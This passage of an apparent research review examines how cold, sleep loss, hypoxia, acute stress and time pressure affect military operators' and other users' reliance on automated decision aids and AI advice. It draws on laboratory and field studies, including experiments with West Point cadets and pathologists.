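Soldiers at a mountain post are usually cold as well as short of oxygen, and Shaw argues that extreme cold weakens their judgement further. Cold makes hands clumsy and can make people miss signals, but in many experiments it left reasoning largely unchanged. No experiment seems to have tested whether cold people accept more wrong advice from a machine. In the field, cold also tends to come with lost sleep, hunger and exertion, which can make its effects worse or partly cancel them.

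### Discomfort and arousal

Researchers explain the effects of cold on thinking in two ways. According to the distraction theory, the discomfort of cold draws attention away from the task. According to the arousal theory, mild cold makes people more alert and may help them perform better.

The two theories make different predictions about decision aids. An operator distracted by the cold has less attention for checking and, on Parasuraman and Manzey's account, would first withdraw attention from whatever seems to be working well, such as a reliable aid. An operator aroused by the cold might notice a wrong cue that a warm, drowsy one would miss.

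There is some physical evidence of arousal in the cold. In *Moderate cold exposure shortens evoked potential latencies in humans*, Van Orden, Ahlers and colleagues recorded the brain responses of up to six young men to sights and sounds, in air at 4 °C and at 22 °C. The responses consistently came sooner in the cold, although core temperature did not change. However, a faster brain response to a sound does not imply better judgement of a radar track.

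Both theories could be right at different temperatures or for different tasks. Hancock (1986), in *Sustained attention under thermal stress*, describes early experiments in which people performed best under moderate thermal stress. He also cites Davies and Parasuraman's 1982 conclusion that cold impairs monitoring, but notes that such views rested on a few early studies.

### Fifteen minutes at minus 10 °C

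A recent experiment supports the distraction explanation. Falla, Masè and colleagues (2026), in *Cold stress impacts cognitive performance in healthy volunteers*, put 23 people in a climate chamber at 20, 5 and −10 °C, in random order on the same day, for 15 minutes at each temperature. The volunteers wore thick sweaters and down jackets, and their core and chest skin temperatures did not change.

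At each temperature, the participants pressed a button whenever a signal appeared, matched symbols to digits, and took the same virtual-balloon test of risk taking as the rescue staff.

| Measure | 20 °C | 5 °C | −10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 267 ms | 271 ms | 277 ms |
| Lapses (reactions of 355 ms or more) in three minutes | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Time to match a symbol | 1.60 s | 1.60 s | 1.65 s |
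| Pumps per unburst balloon | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Self-rated stress (0 to 100) | 24 | 35 | 57 |
| Self-rated performance (0 very good, 100 very bad) | 38 | 43 | 47 |

A delay of a hundredth of a second hardly matters to someone checking an aid. The extra lapses matter more, because an operator whose attention drifts may miss something the aid has failed to flag. But the evidence for these lapses is weak (p = 0.048 for −10 °C against 20 °C), and the volunteers did not make significantly more mistakes when matching symbols.

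Falla and colleagues conclude that discomfort distracted the volunteers, perhaps because their hands were cold, although the study did not measure hand temperature. Their data support this only in part. If discomfort slowed people down, those who felt colder should have tended to react more slowly, but at −10 °C there was almost no correlation between how cold people felt and how quickly they reacted. People who felt more stressed did tend to be slower, although this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). With only 23 volunteers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between discomfort and reaction time.

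The volunteers took slightly fewer risks with the balloon at −10 °C, whereas Pighin's students took more risks with losses when short of oxygen. Greater caution in the cold could also raise or lower an officer's reliance on the machine, because a cautious officer might overrule it less or check it more.

Cold people may have some idea of how well they are performing. At −10 °C, people with slower reactions rated their own performance worse (a correlation of 0.63). The average rating also got worse as the chamber got colder, although the differences between temperatures were not significant. In Hockey's model, this awareness would give people a reason to try harder.

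### Longer and deeper cold

Fifteen minutes in a down jacket is a mild test of the effects of cold. Longer exposures give mixed results, though reasoning generally declines less than other abilities. *A meta analysis of performance response under thermal stressors* (Hancock, Ross and Szalma, 2007) combined 528 results from 49 publications on heat and cold. Thermal stress impaired thinking least, and had larger effects on perception and on tasks that combine thought with movement.

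*Effects of skin and mild core cooling on cognitive function* (Wallace, 2023) compared the effects of cold skin and a mildly cooled core. Men sat in air at 0 °C until their core temperature had fallen by up to 0.8 °C. They took 274 milliseconds to react to a simple signal in comfortable conditions, 267 with cold skin alone, and nearly 300 once their core had begun to cool. Neither time in the cold differed reliably from the time in comfortable conditions. The men also made no more errors in the cold on any test, including tests of working memory and a flanker task.

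In a flanker task, people respond to one symbol while ignoring its neighbours, which may point to the wrong answer. This is a little like resisting a wrong cue from an automated aid, but participants know that the neighbours are irrelevant, while an operator has good reason to think that the aid is right.

*Human Psychological Performance in Cold Environments*, a chapter in a US military medical textbook, reports that a lower core body temperature slows difficult calculations, and probably reasoning too, but doesn't make them less accurate if people have enough time. A staff officer comparing two supply routes usually has that time, but an air defence crew might not.

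People can also keep their thinking steady for a long time in the cold. In *Cognitive Performance during a 24-Hour Cold Exposure Survival Simulation*, participants' performance barely changed over the day despite constant shivering, little food and lack of sleep. They could exercise gently to keep warm, and their core temperature fell only slightly. The study had few participants and could not determine which of these conditions helped or harmed their performance.

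### Cold soldiers on watch

The Canadian military tested cold soldiers on tasks closer to their work. *Effect of various environmental stressors on target detection, identification, and marksmanship* (Tikuisis and Keefe, 2007) describes a three-hour trial with 12 men in a shooting simulator. The men stood still in air at 0 °C, wearing shorts, a T-shirt and a suit of tubes that carried water at 5 °C. By the end, their fingers had cooled to about 11 °C and their core temperature averaged 36.3 °C.

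In one task, 60 people appeared in a street, and the men had to shoot only the 15 who raised a weapon. In the other, the men spent an hour on sentry duty, watching a stretch of mountain and desert for vehicles and other targets. They had to identify each target, say where it was and rate how threatening it was. They did both tasks about as well in the cold as at 22 °C.

Tikuisis and Keefe think the men coped because each engagement lasted six seconds or less, which was short enough for them to concentrate and suppress their shivering. Checking a machine's cue can be just as quick. If they are right, a cold operator who has decided to check should be able to do it properly.

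The sentry task is a much weaker test of whether cold makes people miss things. Eight moving targets appeared each hour, for ten seconds each, and across the warm and cold sessions the men spotted only 12 per cent of them, or about one an hour. Cold could hardly have lowered that rate much further, but it might have had a visible effect on an easier watch.

In a separate trial, 13 men lay on an outdoor range in cold weather for about two and a half hours. They fired about 10 per cent sooner in the second half, and their accuracy fell by a similar proportion. Tikuisis and Keefe attribute the faster shooting to arousal. If so, arousal does not necessarily make people more careful, and an operator who speeds up in the cold might also accept a cue sooner. But the trial had no warm session for comparison, and the men may have sped up with practice instead.

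### Numb hands and the cost of a check

Cold has a more certain effect on hands. *Effects of thermal stress on human performance* (1989) finds that it clearly impairs manual dexterity and muscular strength. Opening the data behind a machine's recommendation may take several small, precise movements, while accepting the recommendation often takes a single press. Gloves keep the hands warmer but make small buttons harder to hit.

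Suppose an operator has one minute to deal with 12 cues and must open four readings to check each one. With warm, bare hands, opening a reading takes one second, so the operator can check all 12 cues in 48 seconds. If thick gloves raise this to two and a half seconds, each check takes ten seconds and the operator can complete only six. The other six cues go through unchecked, although the operator trusts the machine no more than before.

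Mistakes in pressing buttons make this worse. If a gloved finger hits the right button 95 per cent of the time, an operator who accepts a cue with one press will succeed at that rate, but one who opens four readings with one press each will do so without a mistake only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

Even without a deadline, a check that takes longer may no longer be worth doing. If one in 20 of the supply routes an aid suggests is wrong, and following a wrong one adds two minutes of work, a check that always catches the mistake saves an average of six seconds, so it is worth doing if it takes four seconds but not if it takes ten. Even a ten-second check is worth doing when the mistake could mean firing on a friendly aircraft, but an operator who has got into the habit of skipping checks on supply routes may skip that one too.

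These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate could arise even if cold had no effect on the mind. An experimenter who counted only how much wrong advice cold operators accepted might attribute the errors to poor judgement when cold fingers caused them. Some of those errors would not count as over-reliance, because the operator had no time left to check the advice.

### How stressors combine

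*Effects of heat load and hypobaric hypoxia on cognitive performance* (Bottenheft, Groen and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways two stressors can combine. Their joint effect is additive if it equals the sum of their separate effects. If it is larger than the sum, the stressors amplify each other, and if it is smaller, one partly offsets the other.

A hypothetical operator overlooks 10 of 100 wrong cues when rested and at sea level, 16 after a sleepless night and 14 at altitude. If the effects are additive, the same operator will overlook 20 after a sleepless night at altitude: the original 10, plus six for the lost sleep and four for the altitude. A result of 28 would mean that the two stressors amplified each other, and 15 would mean that one partly offset the other.

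Bottenheft and colleagues tested heat and hypoxia, which helicopter crews can face together. Fifteen people did several computer tasks at once in normal conditions, in heat, at a simulated 13,000 feet, and in heat at that altitude. Heat caused most of the drop in performance. Hypoxia lowered performance only in mental arithmetic, where its effect and that of heat were additive.

The researchers had expected the two stressors to amplify each other, since both may reduce the supply of oxygenated blood to the brain. The additive result suggests separate causes, but 15 people are too few to confirm this. If every score is equally noisy, detecting an amplifying effect half as large as one stressor's effect takes about eight times as many people as detecting that stressor's effect.

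Sleep loss and altitude may well amplify each other's effects. *Sleep loss effects on physiological and cognitive responses to systemic environmental hypoxia* (Fabries, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2022), a review, describes a 1986 experiment that combined a sleepless night with air equivalent to 3,810 metres (12,500 feet). People performed worst on a complex task when they faced both stressors, and the amplification grew with the workload. The review also links poor sleep at altitude to worse thinking, and mountain sickness to worse mood. A soldier who feels well on a mountain after a bad night may therefore still be thinking poorly.

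If this result applies to decision aids, experiments on one stressor at a time could miss the most dangerous situations. The Berlin students checked more carefully after a night awake, but they were at sea level, and the NASA pilots who coped with ten minutes of thin air had not been deprived of sleep. Someone who can compensate for lack of sleep or thin air alone may not be able to make enough effort to compensate for both.

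One stressor can also offset another. Bottenheft and colleagues cite a 1962 experiment in which bursts of noise reduced the harm from lost sleep. The psychologist Donald Broadbent attributed this to arousal, which sleep loss lowers and noise raises. If cold raises arousal too, a tired watchkeeper might stay more alert in a chilly operations room than in a warm one.

Physical activity can offset the effects of cold. *Combined Stressors* (Rawcliffe, 2025) summarises a review by the British defence laboratory Dstl of research on about 30 combinations of stressors. Cold alone reduced dexterity, shooting accuracy and information-processing speed, but exercise in the cold improved all three. Exercise also improved or restored thinking after a sleepless night, whether or not people were short of oxygen. A moving patrol may therefore cope better than a sentry, or a drone operator who has to stay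 in one place to watch a screen.

Rawcliffe also reports that sleep loss and hypoxia together impaired thinking more than sleep loss alone. This could be an additive effect or an amplifying one, because two harmful stressors usually do more damage than one even if neither amplifies the other. The evidence across all these combinations also comes mostly from men (81 per cent of participants).

### After weeks in the field

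Studies of soldiers on long exercises find larger declines than most laboratory studies of cold. *Cognitive Performance changes during a 20-day Winter Military Training Course* followed 58 soldiers, aged about 19, through an exercise in northern Finland. Average scores fell by 14 to 27 per cent on tests of sustained attention and self-control, of reasoning, and of noticing visual changes. The soldiers had been cold, short of sleep and physically active for weeks, so the study can't show how much of the decline was due to cold.

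Lieberman and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive function and mood during acute cold stress after extended military training*, came closer to separating the effects of cold from those of other stressors. Fifteen men had just finished 61 days of US Army Ranger training, during which they slept about four hours a night and ate about 850 kilocalories a day less than they burned. The researchers tested them before and during four hours in air at 10 °C, then repeated the procedure two days later and after 108 days.

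Before the men entered the cold room, the training had already impaired their vigilance, reaction time, pattern recognition, learning and reasoning. The cold then worsened their vigilance and mood. According to *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings*, the cold also impaired pattern recognition. The training therefore affected more abilities than the cold did, including the reasoning a person needs to question a machine.

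These results count against the idea that cold wakes up tired people, at least when they are also underfed and their bodies are cooling. The men's core temperature fell from 36.6 to 36.3 °C by the end of the training, and then to 35.9 °C in the cold room. Only eight of them returned for the last test, too few to show whether cold harms exhausted people more than rested ones. The men were also most exhausted when they first took the tests, so some of their later improvement may have come from practice.

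Hunger probably matters less over a day or two than over weeks. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers* reports laboratory studies in which two days of eating too little impaired thinking during exercise but not at rest. After longer periods of training, the effects of hunger are hard to separate from those of sleep loss and exertion.

Rest can help even if the cold continues afterwards. *Effects of 36-hour recovery on marksmanship and hormone concentrations* describes a ten-day winter survival exercise north of the Arctic Circle, in which researchers gave 26 of 68 soldiers, chosen at random, a 36-hour break after the sixth day. The shooting scores of those who stayed in the field fell from 87.5 to 76.3 out of 100, while the rested soldiers maintained theirs. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from accumulated strain that a break can relieve.

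Commanders may be in a worse state before and after combat than during it. Van den Berg, Michaud and colleagues (2026), in *Physical and mental load of tactical athletes during Arctic military training*, followed 49 Finnish cadets through nearly two weeks of winter training. The second-year cadets, who planned and directed much of it, reported worse mood and more stress and sleepiness while preparing and clearing up than during simulated combat. The first-year cadets, who did more of the physical work, felt worst during the simulated combat.

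The study did not test the cadets' thinking, and the second-year cadets slept in barracks while the others slept in tents. But staff use many course-of-action and intelligence tools before and after the fighting, when these cadets felt worst. Researchers who test commanders only during a mock battle could miss the hours when commanders are least able to question a plan produced by software.

A mock battle may also add little to the effects of a night of training without sleep. *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress* reports on 45 conscripts who fought a simulated close-quarters battle, some after a night's sleep and some after training all night. The battle had little effect on their attention or self-control, and the effect of the sleepless night varied by test.

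### Cold operators and wrong advice

*Decision making in thermally stressful environments*, a 1985 review, identifies three points at which heat or cold could harm a decision. People may miss the signal that a decision is needed, weigh the information less efficiently, or carry out the decision badly. For cold, the evidence is strongest that people carry out decisions badly, because cold affects the hands. There is some evidence that people who are cold miss more signals, and less evidence that they reason badly when they have enough time.

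A cold operator who misses signals may make omission errors, such as failing to spot a vehicle that the software has not marked. The men on sentry duty often missed signals even when warm. Clumsy hands could lead to commission errors, because they make it harder to open the data that would show a cue is wrong. Both problems could occur without the operator trusting the software more.

Shaw's argument also requires that cold make people less willing or less able to doubt a machine's answer. The evidence doesn't rule this out, especially for people who are also exhausted and underfed. But a fall in vigilance or reasoning can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance. The Berlin students, for example, had slower reactions after a night awake but still accepted fewer wrong diagnoses.

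An experiment could separate the effects of cold on the mind from its effects on the hands. Participants would use an aid that is sometimes wrong, in a warm room and a cold one. Half of them would open the underlying data themselves, and the other half would ask an assistant to open it. If cold increased over-reliance only among those who opened the data themselves, the remedy would be controls that work with gloves. If it increased over-reliance in both groups, cold would be affecting how people judge the advice.

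In *The Effects of Cold Exposure, Hypoxia, and Fatigue on Pistol Marksmanship* (Segovia, Salmon and colleagues, 2024), 12 trained marksmen decided whether to shoot targets under three conditions: 24 °C in normal air, 10 °C in normal air, and 10 °C in air with 14.3 per cent oxygen. Researchers could run a similar course with an aid that labels each target, sometimes incorrectly. They would also need a session with low oxygen at 24 °C to tell whether the effects of cold and hypoxia add up or amplify each other.

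## Acute stress and time pressure

When a position comes under fire, the people in it have less time to decide, and their bodies react to the threat. Both are called stress, but either can occur without the other. An hour after an ambush, a patrol leader's heart may still be racing even though he has plenty of time to study the software's suggested route home. A calm radar operator in an exercise may have ten seconds for each track. The distinction matters because a deadline, like numb fingers, can stop people from checking a recommendation even when they are thinking clearly.

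McGuire and Bernkopf tried to separate the effects of stress from those of time pressure. Earlier work had found more reliance on automation under time pressure, but they pointed out that the lack of time alone could have caused this. They therefore stressed people first and then let them decide without a deadline.

### Stress without a deadline

Acute stress speeds up the heart within seconds through the sympathetic nervous system, and raises cortisol over several minutes through a chain of signals from the brain to the adrenal glands. McGuire and Bernkopf triggered both responses with the Trier Social Stress Test, which Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, describe as a mock job interview. Participants get five minutes to prepare, give a five-minute speech to a committee and then do five minutes of mental arithmetic. According to *Stress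 effects on framed decisions*, the committee stays reserved, and participants are told that a camera is recording them. In the placebo version, they give a speech and do easier sums alone in a room. The full test reliably raises cortisol because participants cannot control what happens and know that others are judging them.

The 80 participants came from the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Their average age was 32, and 75 of them were on active duty. After the full test (39 people) or the placebo (41), they spent 100 rounds guessing the next number in a pattern of ones, twos and threes. In each round they chose a number, saw an AI partner's choice and gave a final answer. The partner switched every ten rounds between one that was right 90 per cent of the time and one that was right 60 per cent of the time, but the experimenters had told participants that both were right about 90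 per cent of the time. Each correct answer earned 40 cents, but only half the participants knew this while they worked.

The interview stressed people, raising their cortisol levels and anxiety scores, which did not rise in the placebo group. But stress had no significant overall effect on how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. They followed the better AI more than the worse one whether or not they were stressed.

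This is evidence against a large effect of stress on reliance, but it does not rule out a moderate one. With groups of about 40, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones. McGuire and Bernkopf had wanted more participants, but the pandemic closed the school. The threat was also over by the time the task began. Participants still had stress hormones in their blood, but nobody was judging them any longer, whereas a commander under fire has to make decisions while the threat continues.

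Stressed participants said they trusted both AIs more, which McGuire and Bernkopf had not expected. As with the sleepless sonar operators, stated trust changed without a clear change in reliance.

*Effects of social stress on performance and strain in complex multiple task environments* (Peifer, Sauer and Antoni, 2020) used the same stress test with a more demanding task, in which 51 male students ran a simulated life-support system for two hours. The test raised their cortisol and heart rate but again had no overall effect on performance. It had no overall effect on how strained they felt either. The study did not measure reliance. The result fits Hockey's compensatory control model.

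### The results for men alone

McGuire and Bernkopf report in their abstract that stress affected reliance on the better AI. This finding comes from a separate analysis of the 63 men. Among the men who did not know about the money, those under stress followed the better AI less often than those not under stress (p = 0.034). Stress made no difference among the men who did know.

If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what Shaw's argument predicts. Participants and their partners disagreed in 56 per cent of rounds. Assuming independent errors and evenly spread wrong answers, a three-choice version of the disagreement formula implies that the better AI was right in about 86 per cent of its disagreements, so ignoring it more often would be a mistake, and a case of disuse.

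There are good reasons to doubt that the difference among the men is real. The comparison involves only 31 men, about 15 in each group. The estimated difference is 0.81 standard deviations, but an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.5, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. McGuire and Bernkopf also made no specific prediction about men and examined the men's data separately where the results differed from those of the whole sample, which makes a chance finding more likely. Ten independent tests for effects that do not exist have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The experiment also cannot show that men and women differ, because it had only 17 women, spread over four conditions.

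The effect of the money looks stronger. Among stressed men, those who knew about the money followed the better AI much more often than those who did not (p < 0.001). They also followed the better AI 27 percentage points more often than the worse one, compared with 10 points for stressed men who did not know. This is a subgroup result, but in the whole sample, participants who knew about the money also rated the better AI's reliability more accurately. Stressed people may stop keeping track of how well an aid performs unless they have a reason to care.

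### Slower to overrule

McGuire and Bernkopf found that participants took longer to keep their own answer than to adopt the AI's. Decisions were slowest among people who were stressed, knew about the money and overruled the better AI. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret this delay as more deliberate thought, which would mean that stress had not made these people decide purely by intuition.

The delay is hard to interpret, though. It appeared in only two of the four groups, and one of those was neither stressed nor aware of the money, so the delay did not require stress. Final decisions took an average of 1.1 seconds with the better AI and 1.2 with the worse, which leaves little time for reasoning. People may simply hesitate before contradicting an AI that is usually right. They may also overrule it mostly in rounds that are harder for other reasons.

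Whatever its cause, the delay suggests how a deadline could make people rely more on a machine. If overruling it takes longer than agreeing with it, people who are running out of time will overrule it less.

### Deadlines that increase reliance

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on decision aids is divided, although some researchers treat the effect on tool use in general as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools, and uses this assumption to validate a new measure of how much programmers depend on AI. The test is whether programmers given one hour score higher than those given four.

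Much of the evidence that time pressure makes people depend more on automation comes from Stephen Rice's group. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

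In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) summarise a related experiment that Rice and Keller published the same year. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while people under time pressure tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy.

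Time pressure that makes an operator follow a decision aid can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a hypothetical operator ignores the aid when unhurried and is right 80 per cent of the time. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, a deadline that makes the operator follow it raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the aid is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same deadline lowers accuracy by 20 points. The operator's behaviour changes in the same way in both cases, and nobody catches the aid's mistakes in either.

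A similar rise in use can occur with planning tools. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, asked 16 people, mostly MIT students, to match missiles to missions in five minutes. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds of using the automated planner more often were twice as high in that scenario. But participants there had to plan the strike twice, so some extra use would be expected even without time pressure. Several said afterwards that they should have used the planner after the new orders but had felt too rushed to think of it.

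None of this directly shows that hurried people accept more wrong advice that they could have checked. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) came closer. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants caught fewer of the aid's mistakes when they had 12 seconds, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Some of those misses may have occurred because the deadline was too short for any check, rather than because participants relied too much on the aid.

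### Luggage screeners in a hurry

Rieger and Manzey (2022) found no benefit from hurrying when people searched X-ray images of luggage. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before people inspected the image in one experiment and afterwards in another.

Time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came first. When people looked for themselves before getting the advice, time pressure harmed only those working without an aid. The shorter time limit did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

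Anyone who always followed the aid would have made as many correct decisions as it did. To do worse, participants must have overruled more of its correct recommendations than its incorrect ones, or run out of time. Later papers cite the experiments for different conclusions. Salatino and colleagues say that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* lists the work as evidence of reduced reliance under time pressure. Both can be true, because people can accept some wrong advice and still reject a lot of good advice.

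Hurried screeners also look at less of the evidence. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had people uncover each image bit by bit. When there was no target, people under high time pressure uncovered less of the image before answering. A screener who stops early can miss a weapon the aid has not flagged, which is an omission error.

### Ten seconds for a pathologist

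*Stuck on Suggestions* tested experts on work they do routinely. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

The researchers looked for automation bias and for anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first figure seen. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert's estimate had been on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold (the minimum for one kind of DNA test) and then moved to the wrong side when the expert used the AI.

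| Measure | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight given to the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The countdown made experts move closer to the AI's figure, but wrong advice overturned no more correct judgements than it did without the countdown. Both can be true because a small extra shift rarely moves an answer across the threshold. Suppose an expert's own estimate is 35 per cent and the AI's is 15. If the expert gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.48, the final answer is 25.4, just above the threshold. A weight of 0.54 gives 24.2, just below it. If the expert had started at 45, the final answers would be 30.6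 and 28.8, both above the threshold.

The countdown may have had an effect despite the identical counts of 19, because the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction, even if all the estimates are treated as independent. The overall rate of 7 per cent also understates how often wrong advice misled participants, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right.

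Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because errors in the overturned cases were larger when time was short. But they compared two sets of only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely. A simple t-test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.19, so chance could easily explain the difference.

It may also have been sensible for the experts to give the AI more weight when hurried, since their own estimates got worse. If the AI's typical error was about 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried expert's, the best weight for its advice would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56 under the countdown. The observed rise was almost the same size. Part of that rise may reflect hurried experts being less consistent rather than relying more on the AI, because this measure, like the one in the distance-estimating experiment, also counts changes away from the advice.

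The AI both helped and hurt, with or without the countdown. It reduced the average error, but when experts crossed the threshold because of its advice, they ended up on the wrong side 38 times and on the right side 29 times.

### What a deadline favours

A deadline may favour whichever answer is quickest to reach, which would help explain these results. When a target is hard to find and the aid's answer is already on the screen, accepting that answer saves searching, so hurried people accept it more often. When the target is easy to find, searching takes hardly any longer, so the deadline has less effect.

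A person who has already decided needs time to reconsider. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns emergency medicine, cites a study in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. A deadline would have made them less likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. Under time pressure, an officer who has formed a view of an approaching aircraft before the software labels it may therefore ignore the label, while a colleague who sees the label first may adopt it.

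Answering before seeing the AI's choice can't be the whole explanation, because McGuire and Bernkopf's participants also did this, yet took longer to keep their answer than to change it. They were guessing at a pattern and were probably right only about half the time at first, so they may not have been very attached to their answers. A radar officer with twenty years' experience would probably be more attached. In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts gave the AI less weight.

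In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones. Extra time seems to make people more willing to overrule an aid, but not necessarily better at choosing when. This is only a correlation, and people also take longer over cases that puzzle them. Raising the stakes for some participants made no significant difference to their reliance on the AI, although they tended to defer slightly more to its wrong advice.

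### Too much to do

High workload resembles time pressure, because each extra task leaves less time for the others. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) had 101 students manage several simulated drones with the help of quite reliable automation. Students with a higher workload were more distressed and performed worse, but tended to depend on the automation less, although the researchers had expected them to depend on it more to save effort. Conscientious students were especially likely to override it, apparently because they wanted to take charge.

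Military aviators did the reverse in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). Seventeen active-duty aviators did four computer tasks at once, with automation available for each. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their mental workload was higher. How much they said they trusted automation did not predict whether they used it. People running AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, also chose higher levels of automation in noise than in quiet, which helped to protect their performance.

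The fatigue experiments raised the possibility that people under strain use automation that does tasks for them and neglect automation that only advises them. The aviators and the AutoCAMS operators fit this idea, since both could hand over whole tasks. Rice's target spotters fit it less obviously, because their aid only gave advice. But accepting that advice spared them a difficult search, so it may have felt like handing over the task.

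In an earlier drone experiment, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that distressed students were less accurate only when the automation was unreliable. A reliable aid may therefore hide the effects of stress on its user until it fails.

### Four seconds to decide on an attack

In an experiment by Salatino and colleagues, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy acted as drone operators and decided whether to launch lethal attacks. They had either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. In some blocks, an AI gave a recommendation after they had seen the scenario. The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase over-reliance on the AI.

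The paper reports no effect of time pressure or AI advice on how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and 2 per cent of those where it clearly was not, so neither figure had much room to change. They attacked in 60 per cent of the morally difficult scenarios, but neither choice was plainly wrong in those. The paper does not report how often participants accepted incorrect recommendations, so it can't show whether over-reliance rose.

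Their sense of responsibility did change, averaging 75 when they decided alone and 69 with the AI on a scale from −100 to 100. It was also slightly lower with 4 seconds than with 15 (71 against 73), and the drop was clearest in the morally difficult scenarios. Salatino and colleagues see this as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance, but people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed the machine. The finding is still concerning because Skitka's most error-prone students also tended to feel less responsible.

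## What military officers do, and what operations show

Most people in the experiments so far were students, and military officers may treat a machine's advice differently. Officers know they will answer for a mistake, and many know their equipment well. But they also train to act quickly and follow procedures, which could make them more willing to accept a recommendation. A recent experiment compared future officers with the public, and investigators of real incidents have described how some crews and staffs used their machines in war and at sea.

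### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants looked at an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, each limited to seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random.

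Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
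| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

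The reason for the difference is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may help, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the model this knowledge did not predict who made fewer errors. West Point also selects its students carefully, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the two surveys were three years apart.

Low skill may explain some of the public's switching. A practice score of 52 per cent is about what people would get by guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of the switches may have been sensible. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

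The figures for algorithm aversion are probably misleading, because their totals (516 and 1,592) seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which the random design would have produced any AI advice at all (about 524 and 1,560). Rejecting right advice should mean keeping a wrong answer after the AI has given the right one. If the totals do include rounds of agreement, someone who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as averse to the algorithm.

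A rough correction assumes that participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice and that the AI was right half the time. On those assumptions, cadets kept a wrong answer in about half of the cases where the AI could have corrected them, compared with about four-fifths for the public. The cadets may therefore have been better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, although the published comparison shows no difference in aversion.

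Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The "tested" advisers were wrong just as often, so the description carried no information in this experiment, though Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. How well an officer does by responding to such descriptions will depend on whether the military tests its systems honestly or oversells them.

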